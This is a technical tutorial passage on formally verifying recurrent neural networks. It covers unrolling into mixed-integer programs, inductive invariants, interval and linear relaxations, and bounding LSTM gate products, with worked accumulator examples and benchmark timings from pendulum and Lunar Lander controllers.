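# Verifying recurrent neural networks through unrolling and inductive invariants

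## What a recurrent network computes and what can be proved about it

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time, where an item might be a slice of audio, a word or a sensor reading. After each item it updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which it uses when it reads the next item. Its output can therefore depend on everything it has read so far, whereas a feed-forward network computes each output from the current input alone. Engineers use recurrent networks to recognise speakers, translate text, model physical systems and control machines.

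Like other neural networks, recurrent networks sometimes fail badly on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. Testing can cover only finitely many sequences, while even one number between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many values. Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that no allowed input sequence leads to a forbidden result. Memory makes such proofs harder because an early input can cause a failure many steps later and because some networks run indefinitely.

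### From one time step to the next

The plain kind of recurrent network, also known as an Elman network, follows two equations:

$$h_t = \varphi(W x_t + H h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = V h_t + d$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at time step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is the output. Training sets the matrices $W$, $H$, $V$ and the vectors $b$, $d$, and the network then uses the same values at every step. The activation function $\varphi$ acts on each component separately. Common choices are ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and tanh, which maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1. The starting state $h_0$ is usually the zero vector.

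Networks can also stack several recurrent layers. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) give equations in which each layer combines its own state from the previous time step with the current state of the layer below. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) suggests viewing the whole network as an automaton with infinitely many states, whose transition function takes the current hidden state and the next input and returns the next hidden state. Verification then means determining which states the automaton can reach.

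The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a more elaborate design. Plain networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal shrinks as it travels back through many steps. An LSTM eases this by carrying a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and by controlling it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) produces:

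$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate how much of the result goes into $h_t$. Suppose the cell state is a single number, currently 2. If the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate −1, the new cell state is 0.9·2 + 0.5·(−1) = 1.3. With an output gate of 0.5, $h_t$ is 0.5·tanh(1.3), or about 0.43. Both $c_t$ and $h_t$ pass to the next step, so for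 verification the hidden state of an LSTM is the pair. A plain ReLU network is piecewise linear, whereas an LSTM contains curved functions and, worse for verification, products of two quantities that both vary.

### Two networks small enough for hand calculation

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) explains its method on an accumulator, a network with one hidden neuron that adds up its inputs. Its update is h' = ReLU(h + x), where h is the current state, h' is the next state, h starts at 0 and x lies in [−3, 3]. The leaky accumulator halves the current state before adding the input, so h' = ReLU(0.5h + x), with h starting at 0 and x in [0, 1]. The table shows both over four steps, with inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3 for the accumulator and a constant 1 for the leaky accumulator.

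| Step | Accumulator | Leaky accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | max(0, 0 + 0.5) = 0.5 | max(0, 0 + 1) = 1 |
| 2 | max(0, 0.5 + 1.5) = 2 | max(0, 0.5 + 1) = 1.5 |
| 3 | max(0, 2 − 1) = 1 | max(0, 0.75 + 1) = 1.75 |
| 4 | max(0, 1 − 3) = 0 | max(0, 0.875 + 1) = 1.875 |

At the accumulator's fourth step the sum is −2, so ReLU resets the state to its initial value of 0, which contains no information about the earlier inputs. Until such a reset, each input stays in the state at full weight, so a constant input of 3 produces the states 3, 6, 9 and so on, or 3t after t steps.

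The leaky accumulator halves its state at every step, so an input of 1 at step 1 contributes only 0.125 to the state at step 4. If every input is 1, the largest value allowed, the state after t steps is 2 − 2/2ᵗ, which approaches 2 but never reaches it.

### Questions with and without a last time step

A verification question needs a set of allowed inputs and a set of bad outputs. The bounded question is whether the network avoids the bad outputs on every allowed sequence of T time steps, where the horizon T is fixed. The unbounded question is whether it avoids them on allowed sequences of every length.

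The same network can satisfy a property over a fixed number of steps but violate it over unlimited time. Suppose the bad outputs of the accumulator are the states above 15. The property holds over five steps, since each step adds at most 3, but fails over unlimited time, because six inputs of 3 bring the state to 18. Those six inputs are a counterexample, an allowed input sequence that leads to a bad output, and anyone can confirm it by running the network.

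Speaker recognition is a realistic example of a question about finitely many time steps, since each voice sample ends. Jacoby and colleagues trained networks that take in a voice sample and choose among 20 possible speakers. For a given sample, they ask whether changing each input number by at most 0.01 can raise the runner-up's score above the winner's at the final step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, state the general form of this property, which is called local robustness. It allows the input at each time step to vary within a radius ε of its recorded value and requires the correct class to keep the highest score throughout that neighbourhood.

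A network that controls a machine works in a closed loop, in which its output acts on the machine and the machine's new state becomes its next input. Bollig describes such reactive systems as "supposed to run forever", so verifying them raises unbounded questions. For example, an agent that moves a cart to balance a pole must keep the pole upright at every future step, and a proof for the first hundred steps does not cover the next one. The proof must also track both the state of the cart and pole and the network's memory. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) show in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* that an algorithm can settle every bounded question about piecewise-linear systems, including ReLU networks, but no algorithm can settle every unbounded one.

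### What a feed-forward verifier takes in and returns

Most verification software targets networks without memory. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the field's annual competition, lists the network types for 25 of the 30 benchmarks. None of these is recurrent, although several competing tools can handle recurrent networks. A common way to verify a recurrent network is therefore to turn the question into one or more feed-forward queries. Unrolling, the most direct way, copies the network once per time step, so the query grows with the number of steps.

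A feed-forward query consists of a condition P on the input, a network N, and a condition Q on the output that describes the violation. The verifier must decide whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. Jacoby and colleagues give a small example, a network that outputs ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). To check whether x ≤ 5 guarantees an output below 20, the verifier searches for an x ≤ 5 with an output of at least 20. The input x = −10 gives an output of exactly 20, so the guarantee does not hold.

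In the competition, each verifier receives a network, a specification and a time limit. It can return "unsat" (no violating input exists, so the property holds), "sat" with a counterexample, or "unknown". A correct "sat" or "unsat" scores 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete for a class of questions if it answers each of them, yes or no, in finite time. Two entrants from 2026 show how a tool can lack either one:

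- SobolBox tries many sample inputs, refines the most promising ones, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has seen contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".
- SuperSimple first hunts for a counterexample and then computes guaranteed bounds on the output. If the bounds exclude a violation it reports a proof, and otherwise it returns "unknown". It is incomplete, because some true properties will always get that last answer.

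Rounding can also affect soundness, because proofs usually assume exact real numbers. In 2026 the organisers counted a counterexample as fully correct only if its input met the specification exactly and the network, run in one fixed software environment, produced a violating output. Ladner and colleagues concede that the details of the arithmetic can still change the category of inputs very close to the boundary.

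Exact verification can take a lot of computation. If the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, the ReLU is unstable, and an exact method may have to consider both cases. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, each a simple linear problem. Search methods skip most of them in practice, but the worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network. That will probably remain true because the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

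Bollig's proof of that hardness encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A second expression, ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5, equals 0 only when a is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out fractions. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle fast, and nobody knows how to do that. Without ReLUs, the network is linear and verifying it becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

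It is not known whether an exact method exists for the curved functions in an LSTM. Bollig considers networks that may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, and a broad language for stating their properties. An algorithm that decides every such statement exists only if one exists for real arithmetic with the exponential function. Whether one does is an open question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

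### Relaxations and reachable sets

Verifiers avoid much of this computation through relaxation, which replaces a nonlinear function with simpler bounds that contain it. Any property proved for the bounds also holds for the function. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, Lin and Hong use two parallel lines, s·z below and s·z − s·l above, where s = u/(u − l).

At the accumulator's first step, z lies in [−3, 3], so the lower and upper lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 1.5. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 1.5. At z = −3 it allows an output of −1.5, a state the network can never have. The second step starts from a range that is too wide, so relaxation errors matter more in a recurrent network than in a single pass through a small feed-forward one.

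The reachable set contains all the hidden states the network can be in after a given number of steps, over all allowed inputs. A relaxation encloses this set. For the accumulator, the reachable set is [0, 3] after one step, [0, 6] after two and [0, 3t] after t. For the leaky accumulator, it is [0, 1], then [0, 1.5], then [0, 1.75], and [0, 2 − 2/2ᵗ] after t steps. For a closed loop, Zhang and Xu define the reachable set over the states of the controlled system. They also compute the reverse, the set of starting states from which the system arrives in a chosen target set after t steps.

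If a set that contains the reachable set avoids every bad state, the property holds. If it includes a bad state, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never reach that state. In an example from Hosseini and colleagues, a network reads two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, computes $y_1$ = ReLU($x_2 - x_1$) and $y_2$ = ReLU($x_1 + x_2$), and updates its state by z' = ReLU($y_1 - y_2 + z$), starting from 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. It bounds $y_1$ above by 1 and $y_2$ below by 0, so its upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps. But $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from the same inputs, and $y_1$ never exceeds $y_2$, so the state stays at 0. The interval method therefore cannot prove that z is at most 2 after three steps and has to return "unknown", while an exact method that keeps the link between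 $y_1$ and $y_2$ proves it.

### Inductive invariants

We can answer a bounded question by checking reachable sets one step at a time, but an unbounded question involves infinitely many reachable sets. An inductive invariant is a single set of states that covers them all. It contains the initial state, and no allowed step can leave it, so the state always stays inside. If the set contains no bad states, the network is safe at every horizon.

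The interval [0, 2] is an inductive invariant for the leaky accumulator. It contains the initial state 0. For any h in [0, 2] and any x in [0, 1], the smallest possible next state is 0.5·0 + 0 = 0 and the largest is 0.5·2 + 1 = 2, so the next state is also in [0, 2]. The state therefore stays in [0, 2] for input sequences of every length.

A verifier can also run this check without copying the network for each time step, because the check involves only one step. The verifier determines whether ReLU(0.5h + x) can exceed 2 when h is in [0, 2] and x is in [0, 1]. The hard part is finding a suitable set, which no algorithm can do for every system.

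An interval [0, b] is an invariant for the leaky accumulator exactly when 0.5b + 1 ≤ b, or b ≥ 2. The interval [0, 10] is therefore also an invariant, but it is too wide to prove that the state stays below 5. The interval [0, 1.9] is not an invariant, since a state of 1.9 and an input of 1 give a next state of 1.95. In this case the state really can exceed 1.9, because a constant input of 1 takes it to 1.9375 at step 5. In general, though, a failed check shows only that the proposed set is not an invariant, because the state from which the step leaves the set may be unreachable.

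An invariant for the accumulator must contain the initial state 0. No finite interval [a, b] can be one, because the input 3 takes the state b to b + 3, which lies outside the interval. The same is true of any other bounded set, since it would contain a state within 1 of its least upper bound, and adding 3 to that state exceeds the bound. The unbounded set [0, ∞) is an invariant, but it proves only that the state is never negative. Any finite upper bound on the accumulator must therefore depend on the time step, as h ≤ 3t does.

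## Unrolling a recurrent controller into a mixed-integer program

A useful inductive invariant can be hard to find or may not exist. For a fixed number of time steps, a verifier can take a more mechanical approach, writing out the network at every step as one large system of constraints and using an optimisation solver to search it for a violation. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) did this in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* for an agent that pushes a simulated pendulum to keep it upright. They knew of no earlier method for verifying agents with recurrent networks.

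The agent and the pendulum form a closed loop. At each time step, the agent observes the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. A recurrent ReLU network turns all the observations so far into a push of fixed strength to the left or right, and the pendulum moves to its next state. The question is whether any starting state in a given set can lead to the pendulum leaning more than a chosen angle ε to the left after n steps.

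Every part of the loop must be piecewise linear, meaning it follows a linear formula on each of finitely many regions. A ReLU network meets this condition, but the pendulum does not because gravity acts on it through the sine of the angle. Akintunde and colleagues therefore replaced the physics with a feed-forward ReLU network that approximates it. Their proofs apply to this approximation and carry over to the true equations only with a bound on the difference between the two.

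### Copying the network once per time step

Unrolling turns the recurrent network into a feed-forward one with a layer for each time step. A feed-forward network receives all its inputs at the first layer, however, while a recurrent network receives its third input only at step 3. Later inputs therefore have to wait, and extra units carry them from layer to layer until their turn comes. Akintunde and colleagues describe two ways to do this:

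- *Input on Start* multiplies every input by the input weights in the first layer. The products then wait.
- *Input on Demand* lets the raw inputs wait and multiplies each one by the input weights in the layer that uses it.

The accumulator has an input weight of 1, so both constructions give the same network. For three steps, the first layer outputs $(h_1, x_2, x_3)$. The second layer computes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_1\\ x_2\\ x_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} h_1+x_2\\ x_3\end{pmatrix}$$

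and applies ReLU to the top entry, which gives $h_2$. The third layer adds $x_3$ and applies ReLU again to get $h_3$. The carrying units must leave their values unchanged. An ordinary ReLU unit would turn a waiting input of −2 into 0, so a carrier needs either no activation function or a pair of ReLUs, since v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).

Akintunde and colleagues prove that the unrolled network and the recurrent network give the same output on every input sequence of the chosen length. They show, layer by layer, that the state part of layer k equals the hidden state at step k. A bad output is therefore reachable in one network exactly when it is reachable in the other.

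### One binary variable for each ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, but each unstable ReLU needs one binary variable (0 or 1) to indicate which of its two linear pieces applies.

Suppose y = ReLU(z), and z lies between l and u with l < 0 < u. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give the standard encoding with a binary variable a:

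$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a)$$

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z cannot be positive. The four constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, because either y = z or y = 0 holds throughout its input range.

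Solvers get their speed from relaxing the binary variable, which means letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The largest y that the relaxed constraints allow occurs where the two upper bounds meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

This region is a triangle. Its upper edge is the line that Lin and Hong use, but its lower boundary is ReLU itself, so the triangle is tighter than the region between their two parallel lines.

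*SART* (2026) replaces both −l and u in the encoding with a single constant M, the larger of |l| and |u|. The encoding is still exact when a is binary, but its relaxation can be much looser. For z in [−3, 9], M is 9 and the relaxed upper bound on y is (z + 9)/2. At z = 0 this bound is 4.5, compared with 2.25 for the triangle relaxation.

### Can the accumulator reach 7 at step 3?

Suppose the accumulator receives three inputs, each in [−3, 3], whose sum is at most 4. Three methods of checking whether its state can reach 7 at step 3 give three different upper limits on that state.

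The interval method handles each input separately, so it cannot use the limit on their sum. Each step adds at most 3, which gives the upper bounds $h_1 \le 3$, $h_2 \le 6$ and $h_3 \le 9$. Since 9 is above 7, the method returns "unknown".

**Triangles.** The interval bounds put the three ReLU inputs in [−3, 3], [−3, 6] and [−3, 9]. The upper edges of the triangles are then

$$h_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1+3), \qquad h_2 \le \tfrac23(h_1+x_2+3), \qquad h_3 \le \tfrac34(h_2+x_3+3)$$

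Substituting each into the next gives

$$h_3 \le \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac34 x_3 + 4.5$$

This linear program can include the limit on the sum. Later inputs have larger coefficients, so the maximum is at $x_3 = 3$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_1 = -2$, where the objective is −0.5 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 4.5 = 7.75. This bound is tighter than 9 but still inconclusive.

**The exact program.** Three binary variables give eight patterns, which fall into four groups:

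| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Formula for $h_3$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $x_2 + x_3$ | 6 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | $x_3$ | 3 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 6, attained by the inputs −2, 3, 3, so the state cannot reach 7. ReLU discards the −2 at the first step, so that input lowers the sum of the inputs without lowering the state. The triangle relaxation allows $h_1$ to be 0.5 after the same input, and the error grows in later steps.

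A solver rarely has to check every pattern. Here it can branch on $a_1$ alone. If $a_1 = 0$, then $h_1 = 0$, and recomputed intervals give $h_2 \le 3$ and $h_3 \le 6$. If $a_1 = 1$, then $h_1 = x_1$, and the triangle relaxations for the other two steps give $h_3 \le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + \tfrac34 x_3 + 3.75$, which is at most 6.5. Both bounds on $h_3$ are below 7, so the solver doesn't need to branch further.

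### The pendulum as one program

For the closed loop, Akintunde and colleagues' tool RNSVerify creates variables for the pendulum's state, the observation and the action at every step. It adds constraints that link each state to its observation, the observations so far to the action, and the action to the next state. It also adds the negation of the property, for instance that the angle at step n is at most −ε. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they form a counterexample that includes the state and action at each step. If no such values exist, the property holds.

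The tool also handles properties such as "the pendulum reaches region B within k steps and stays in region A until then". It checks one step at a time whether every remaining path has reached B. If some have not, it checks that they are all still in A and continues with those paths only.

Akintunde and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units and let the pendulum start up to π/64 radians to the right of vertical, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3 that could carry it further right. They tested horizons from one to eight steps and four values of ε, on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. For ε = π/10 the sizes and solving times were:

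| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand | Seconds, Input on Start | Seconds, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74.0 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.7 |

From four steps on, Input on Demand was faster in every test. Its carrying units hold only a small observation, whereas those of Input on Start hold a product with 16 entries. But the times do not rise steadily with the number of steps. Input on Demand took 31.9 seconds at seven steps and 0.7 at eight. Such jumps probably depend more on whether the property holds than on the size of the program, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds but must exclude every pattern to prove the property.

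In one counterexample, with three steps and ε = π/70 (about 0.045 radians), the pendulum starts upright and at rest. The agent repeatedly pushes left, and never right, until the angle is −0.046 and the pendulum is falling left at a speed of 0.472. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the agent after finding such a counterexample, then verifying it again.

### Writing each hidden state only once

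RNSVerify encodes each action with a separate network, so it recomputes earlier hidden states with new variables. The network for the first action has one copy of the recurrent layer, the network for the second has two, and so on. After T steps the program contains 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 copies, or 36 for eight steps. Each network also has units that hold inputs until they are needed. The variable counts that Akintunde and colleagues report grow with the cube of the number of steps under both constructions.

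Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, remove the repetition. Their encoding is recursive: the constraints for step t use the variables that already represent the hidden state at step t − 1. In symbols, the set of possible hidden states after step t is

$$I_t = \{\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W x + H h + b) \;:\; x \in C_t,\; h \in I_{t-1}\,\}$$

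where $C_t$ is the set of inputs allowed at step t. Each hidden state appears once, no unit has to carry inputs forward, and eight steps need eight copies. For an accumulator that has to act at each of three steps, the recursive program has three ReLUs, while RNSVerify's has six: three for $h_1$, two for $h_2$ and one for $h_3$.

The recursive encoding is just as exact and extends the earlier work. It covers networks with several recurrent layers, whereas Akintunde and colleagues define their unrolling for a single layer. It also allows environments where the same action can lead to several next states, for example because of wind, and the solver looks for a violation among all the possible outcomes.

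### Bounds through time and adaptive splitting

The recursive program still contains a binary variable for each ReLU that might be unstable. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) remove some of these variables before the solver starts. They first run a fast method called bound propagation through time. It begins with an interval for each component of the environment's state and of the hidden state, passes these intervals through one step of the closed loop, and starts the next step from the resulting intervals. If the final intervals satisfy the property, the property is proved. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", as in the previous section's example with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and state z.

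Even an inconclusive run yields an interval for every ReLU input, and a technique called adaptive splitting uses these intervals to remove binary variables. The verifier replaces a ReLU with y = z if its interval contains no negative numbers, and with y = 0 if it contains no positive numbers. In the example with z, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in [0, 2], so its ReLU is stable, and only two of the network's three ReLUs need a binary variable at each step.

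The gain depends on the network, as the two running examples show. In the leaky accumulator, 0.5h + x is never negative, so intervals prove every ReLU stable and the program becomes purely linear. In the accumulator, the interval for the ReLU input at step t is [−3, 3t], which contains both negative and positive values at every step, so adaptive splitting removes no binary variables.

### The Lunar Lander comparison

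Hosseini and colleagues compared the three approaches on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. The agent observes its position, its angle and whether each leg touches the ground. It can fire the main engine, fire a left or right engine, or do nothing, and wind makes the outcome uncertain. Its network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property is that the craft's tilt is smaller than ε at step t, for t from 1 to 10 and for ε equal to π/30, π/20 and π/10. Each run had a limit of 10,000 seconds on a workstation with a 16-core processor. For ε = π/30 the times in seconds were:

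| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with interval bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from writing each hidden state once. At five steps, the recursive encoding was about 110 times faster than RNSVerify, which ran out of time at every longer horizon. Interval bounds alone were enough to answer the questions for one and two steps almost instantly, and one of the three questions for step 3, but none for later steps.

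At ten steps, combining the recursive encoding with bounds and adaptive splitting was between 3.5 and 4 times faster than using the recursive encoding alone, depending on ε. This is less than the further gain of around an order of magnitude that Hosseini and colleagues describe at longer horizons. Between steps five and ten, the combined method's time grew by a factor of 8, compared with 18 for the recursive encoding alone. These timings come from one trained policy, so the ratios could differ for other networks.

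### Why every bounded question has an answer

A timeout means only that the solver needed more time, because every bounded question about a piecewise-linear system is decidable, meaning an algorithm can settle it. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using properties stated in linear temporal logic, a language for claims about sequences. Its bounded formulas refer only to a fixed number of steps. For instance, "the agent reaches the target within three steps" means that it is there at step 0, 1, 2 or 3. Any bounded formula breaks down into finitely many statements of the form "after i steps, this linear inequality holds", joined by "and", "or" and "not".

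Each of these statements leads to a finite program. If one step of the system needs m variables, then t steps need at most (t + 1)m, because the recursive definition adds one set of variables per step. The binary variables have finitely many combinations of values, and fixing one combination leaves a linear program, which an algorithm can solve exactly. The algorithm can therefore try each combination in turn until it finds a violation or runs out of cases. The table of patterns for the accumulator is a small example of this method.

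The proof needs both piecewise-linear activations and a finite time horizon. An LSTM's gates are curved and cannot be split into finitely many linear pieces, so verifiers bound them instead. Without a last time step, unrolling produces infinitely many constraints.

### How the cost grows with the horizon

A network with n hidden units has up to nT unstable ReLUs over T steps, so the recursive program can need nT binary variables. With 64 units and 20 steps, that is 1,280 variables and 2¹²⁸⁰ activation patterns. The environment may add more, since its approximation also contains pieces to choose between. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes unrolling as exponential in the horizon, which fits the search through the patterns but not the size of the program, which grows only linearly.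 In a task where two or four agents with small recurrent networks have to reach landmarks, Hosseini and colleagues found that the time rose almost exponentially over the nine steps they tested.

Experience with feed-forward networks suggests that 1,280 binary variables could be too many. Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP encoding on a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. It proved 40% of the images robust, while attacks had shown that at most 90% could be. Difficulty does not depend on size alone. The same paper includes a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, on which a different kind of verifier settled every image.

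The number of unstable ReLUs can also be far below nT. Zhang and Xu compute exact reachable sets for closed loops without building an unrolled network, and their method also needs one binary variable per unstable ReLU. In their example, two carts joined by springs, the combined network has 12 hidden units. Computing the fifth state takes four passes through the network and thus 48 ReLU activations, of which only nine were unstable. The set of starting states was small, which helps keep the intervals narrow.

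If there are too many unstable ReLUs, Zhang and Xu let the user cap the number of binary variables. Their method scores each unstable ReLU by the area of its triangle, −l·u/2, and treats only those with the highest scores exactly, choosing across all layers and time steps at once. The result is still sound. In the accumulator example the scores are 4.5, 9 and 13.5 for steps 1, 2 and 3, so the later steps get binary variables first:

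| Binary variables | ReLUs treated exactly | Upper bound on $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7.75 |
| 1 | step 3 | 7.33 |
| 2 | steps 2 and 3 | 6.5 |
| 3 | all | 6 |

Two binary variables are enough to prove that the state cannot reach 7. But the score is only a rule of thumb. With a single binary variable, treating step 2 exactly would give a bound of 7.125, tighter than the 7.33 from step 3.

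These savings delay the growth but do not stop it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still lists recurrent policies and long horizons among the open challenges. Marzari and Marchesini conclude that exact verification is the wrong goal for recurrent agents because it needs an explicit model of the environment and because a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a policy that often fails from one that rarely does. Their alternative samples hidden states that the trained policy can plausibly produce and estimates what share of them leads to a bad action, with a statistical bound ε on the error. This scales to settings where exact tools do not apply, but when the estimate is zero, the true share may still be as high as ε. An MILP solver that finishes without finding a counterexample has ruled out every bad input sequence, but only within its model of the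 environment and up to the last unrolled time step.

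## Bounding an LSTM classifier step by step

Verifiers can encode a ReLU network exactly, but they bound an LSTM because its functions are curved. The example here is an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It reads each image as a sequence of slices, one per time step, and scores each of the ten digits after the last slice. The task is to prove that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot alter the predicted label.

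For each wrong digit, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct digit's score minus the wrong digit's score. If all nine bounds are positive, the label cannot change. If any bound is negative, the result is "unknown". Verifiers use binary search to find the certified radius, which is the largest ε for which the proof succeeds.

### Products of two varying quantities

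An LSTM multiplies a gate by another signal in three places at every time step. Two of these products, the input gate times the candidate and the output gate times the tanh of the cell state, have the form σ(x)·tanh(y). The third, the forget gate times the previous cell state, has the form σ(x)·y. In all three products, both x and y vary with the input sequence.

A mixed-integer linear program cannot express a product such as σ(x)·tanh(y) exactly, because the product's slope in y depends on x and changes from point to point. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the surface is neither convex nor concave, and that no closed formula gives the best bounding planes. Verifiers therefore search for good planes numerically or derive formulas for reasonably good ones.

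### Two planes around a curved surface

Take the product h = σ(x)·tanh(y), with x between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. Interval multiplication bounds each factor separately. Since σ(x) lies in [0.5, 0.881] and tanh(y) in [0, 0.762], h lies in [0, 0.671]. A pair of planes gives bounds that move with x and y:

$$0.38\,y \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; 0.09\,x + 0.5\,y + 0.01$$

The lower plane is valid because σ(x) is at least 0.5 and tanh(y) is at least 0.76y on this box. The upper plane is valid because the largest value of h − 0.09x − 0.5y on the box is just under 0.01.

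| x | y | True value of h | Bounds from the planes | Bounds from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.671 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.19 | 0 to 0.671 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.19 to 0.35 | 0 to 0.671 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.381 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 0 to 0.671 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.671 | 0.38 to 0.69 | 0 to 0.671 |

The planes are 0.16 apart on average, about a quarter of the interval's width. At the last corner, however, the upper plane is slightly above the interval's limit, so planes are no better for finding the largest value of h alone. They help because they preserve the relation between h, x and y. If a later layer computes h − 0.5y, intervals bound the result by [−0.5, 0.671], as if h could be large while y is 0. Subtracting 0.5y from both planes gives a lower bound of −0.12y and an upper bound of 0.09x + 0.01, so the result lies in [−0.12, 0.19]. The true range is [−0.119, 0.185].

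The plane 0.145x + 0.67y − 0.29 also lies below the surface everywhere on the box, at the same average distance as 0.38y. The better choice depends on the rest of the network. For a lower bound on h + x + y, 0.38y is better because it gives 0, while the steeper plane gives −0.29. For h − x − y, the steeper plane is better, giving −2.33 instead of −2.62.

### Working backward through two time steps

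Bounds for single operations still have to be combined into a bound on the margin. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, did this for recurrent networks by starting at the output and substituting backward until only the inputs remained. The plain network from the first section shows how it works. Write $z_t = W x_t + H h_{t-1} + b$ for what enters the activation function φ at step t, so that $h_t = \varphi(z_t)$. After two steps the margin is

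$$m = c_2 h_2 + d$$

where the row vector $c_2$ is the correct class's output weights minus the wrong class's, and d is the difference between their constants.

Suppose the verifier already knows a range for each entry of $z_2$. On that range it can bound φ between a lower and an upper line. To bound m from below, it uses the lower line for each neuron whose entry in $c_2$ is positive. If the entry is negative, a larger activation makes m smaller, so the verifier uses the upper line. Let the vectors $\lambda_2$ and $\delta_2$ hold the chosen slopes and intercepts, and let $\Lambda_2 = c_2 \odot \lambda_2$. Then

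$$m \;\ge\; \Lambda_2 z_2 + c_2\delta_2 + d \;=\; \Lambda_2 H h_1 + \Lambda_2 W x_2 + \Lambda_2 b + c_2\delta_2 + d$$

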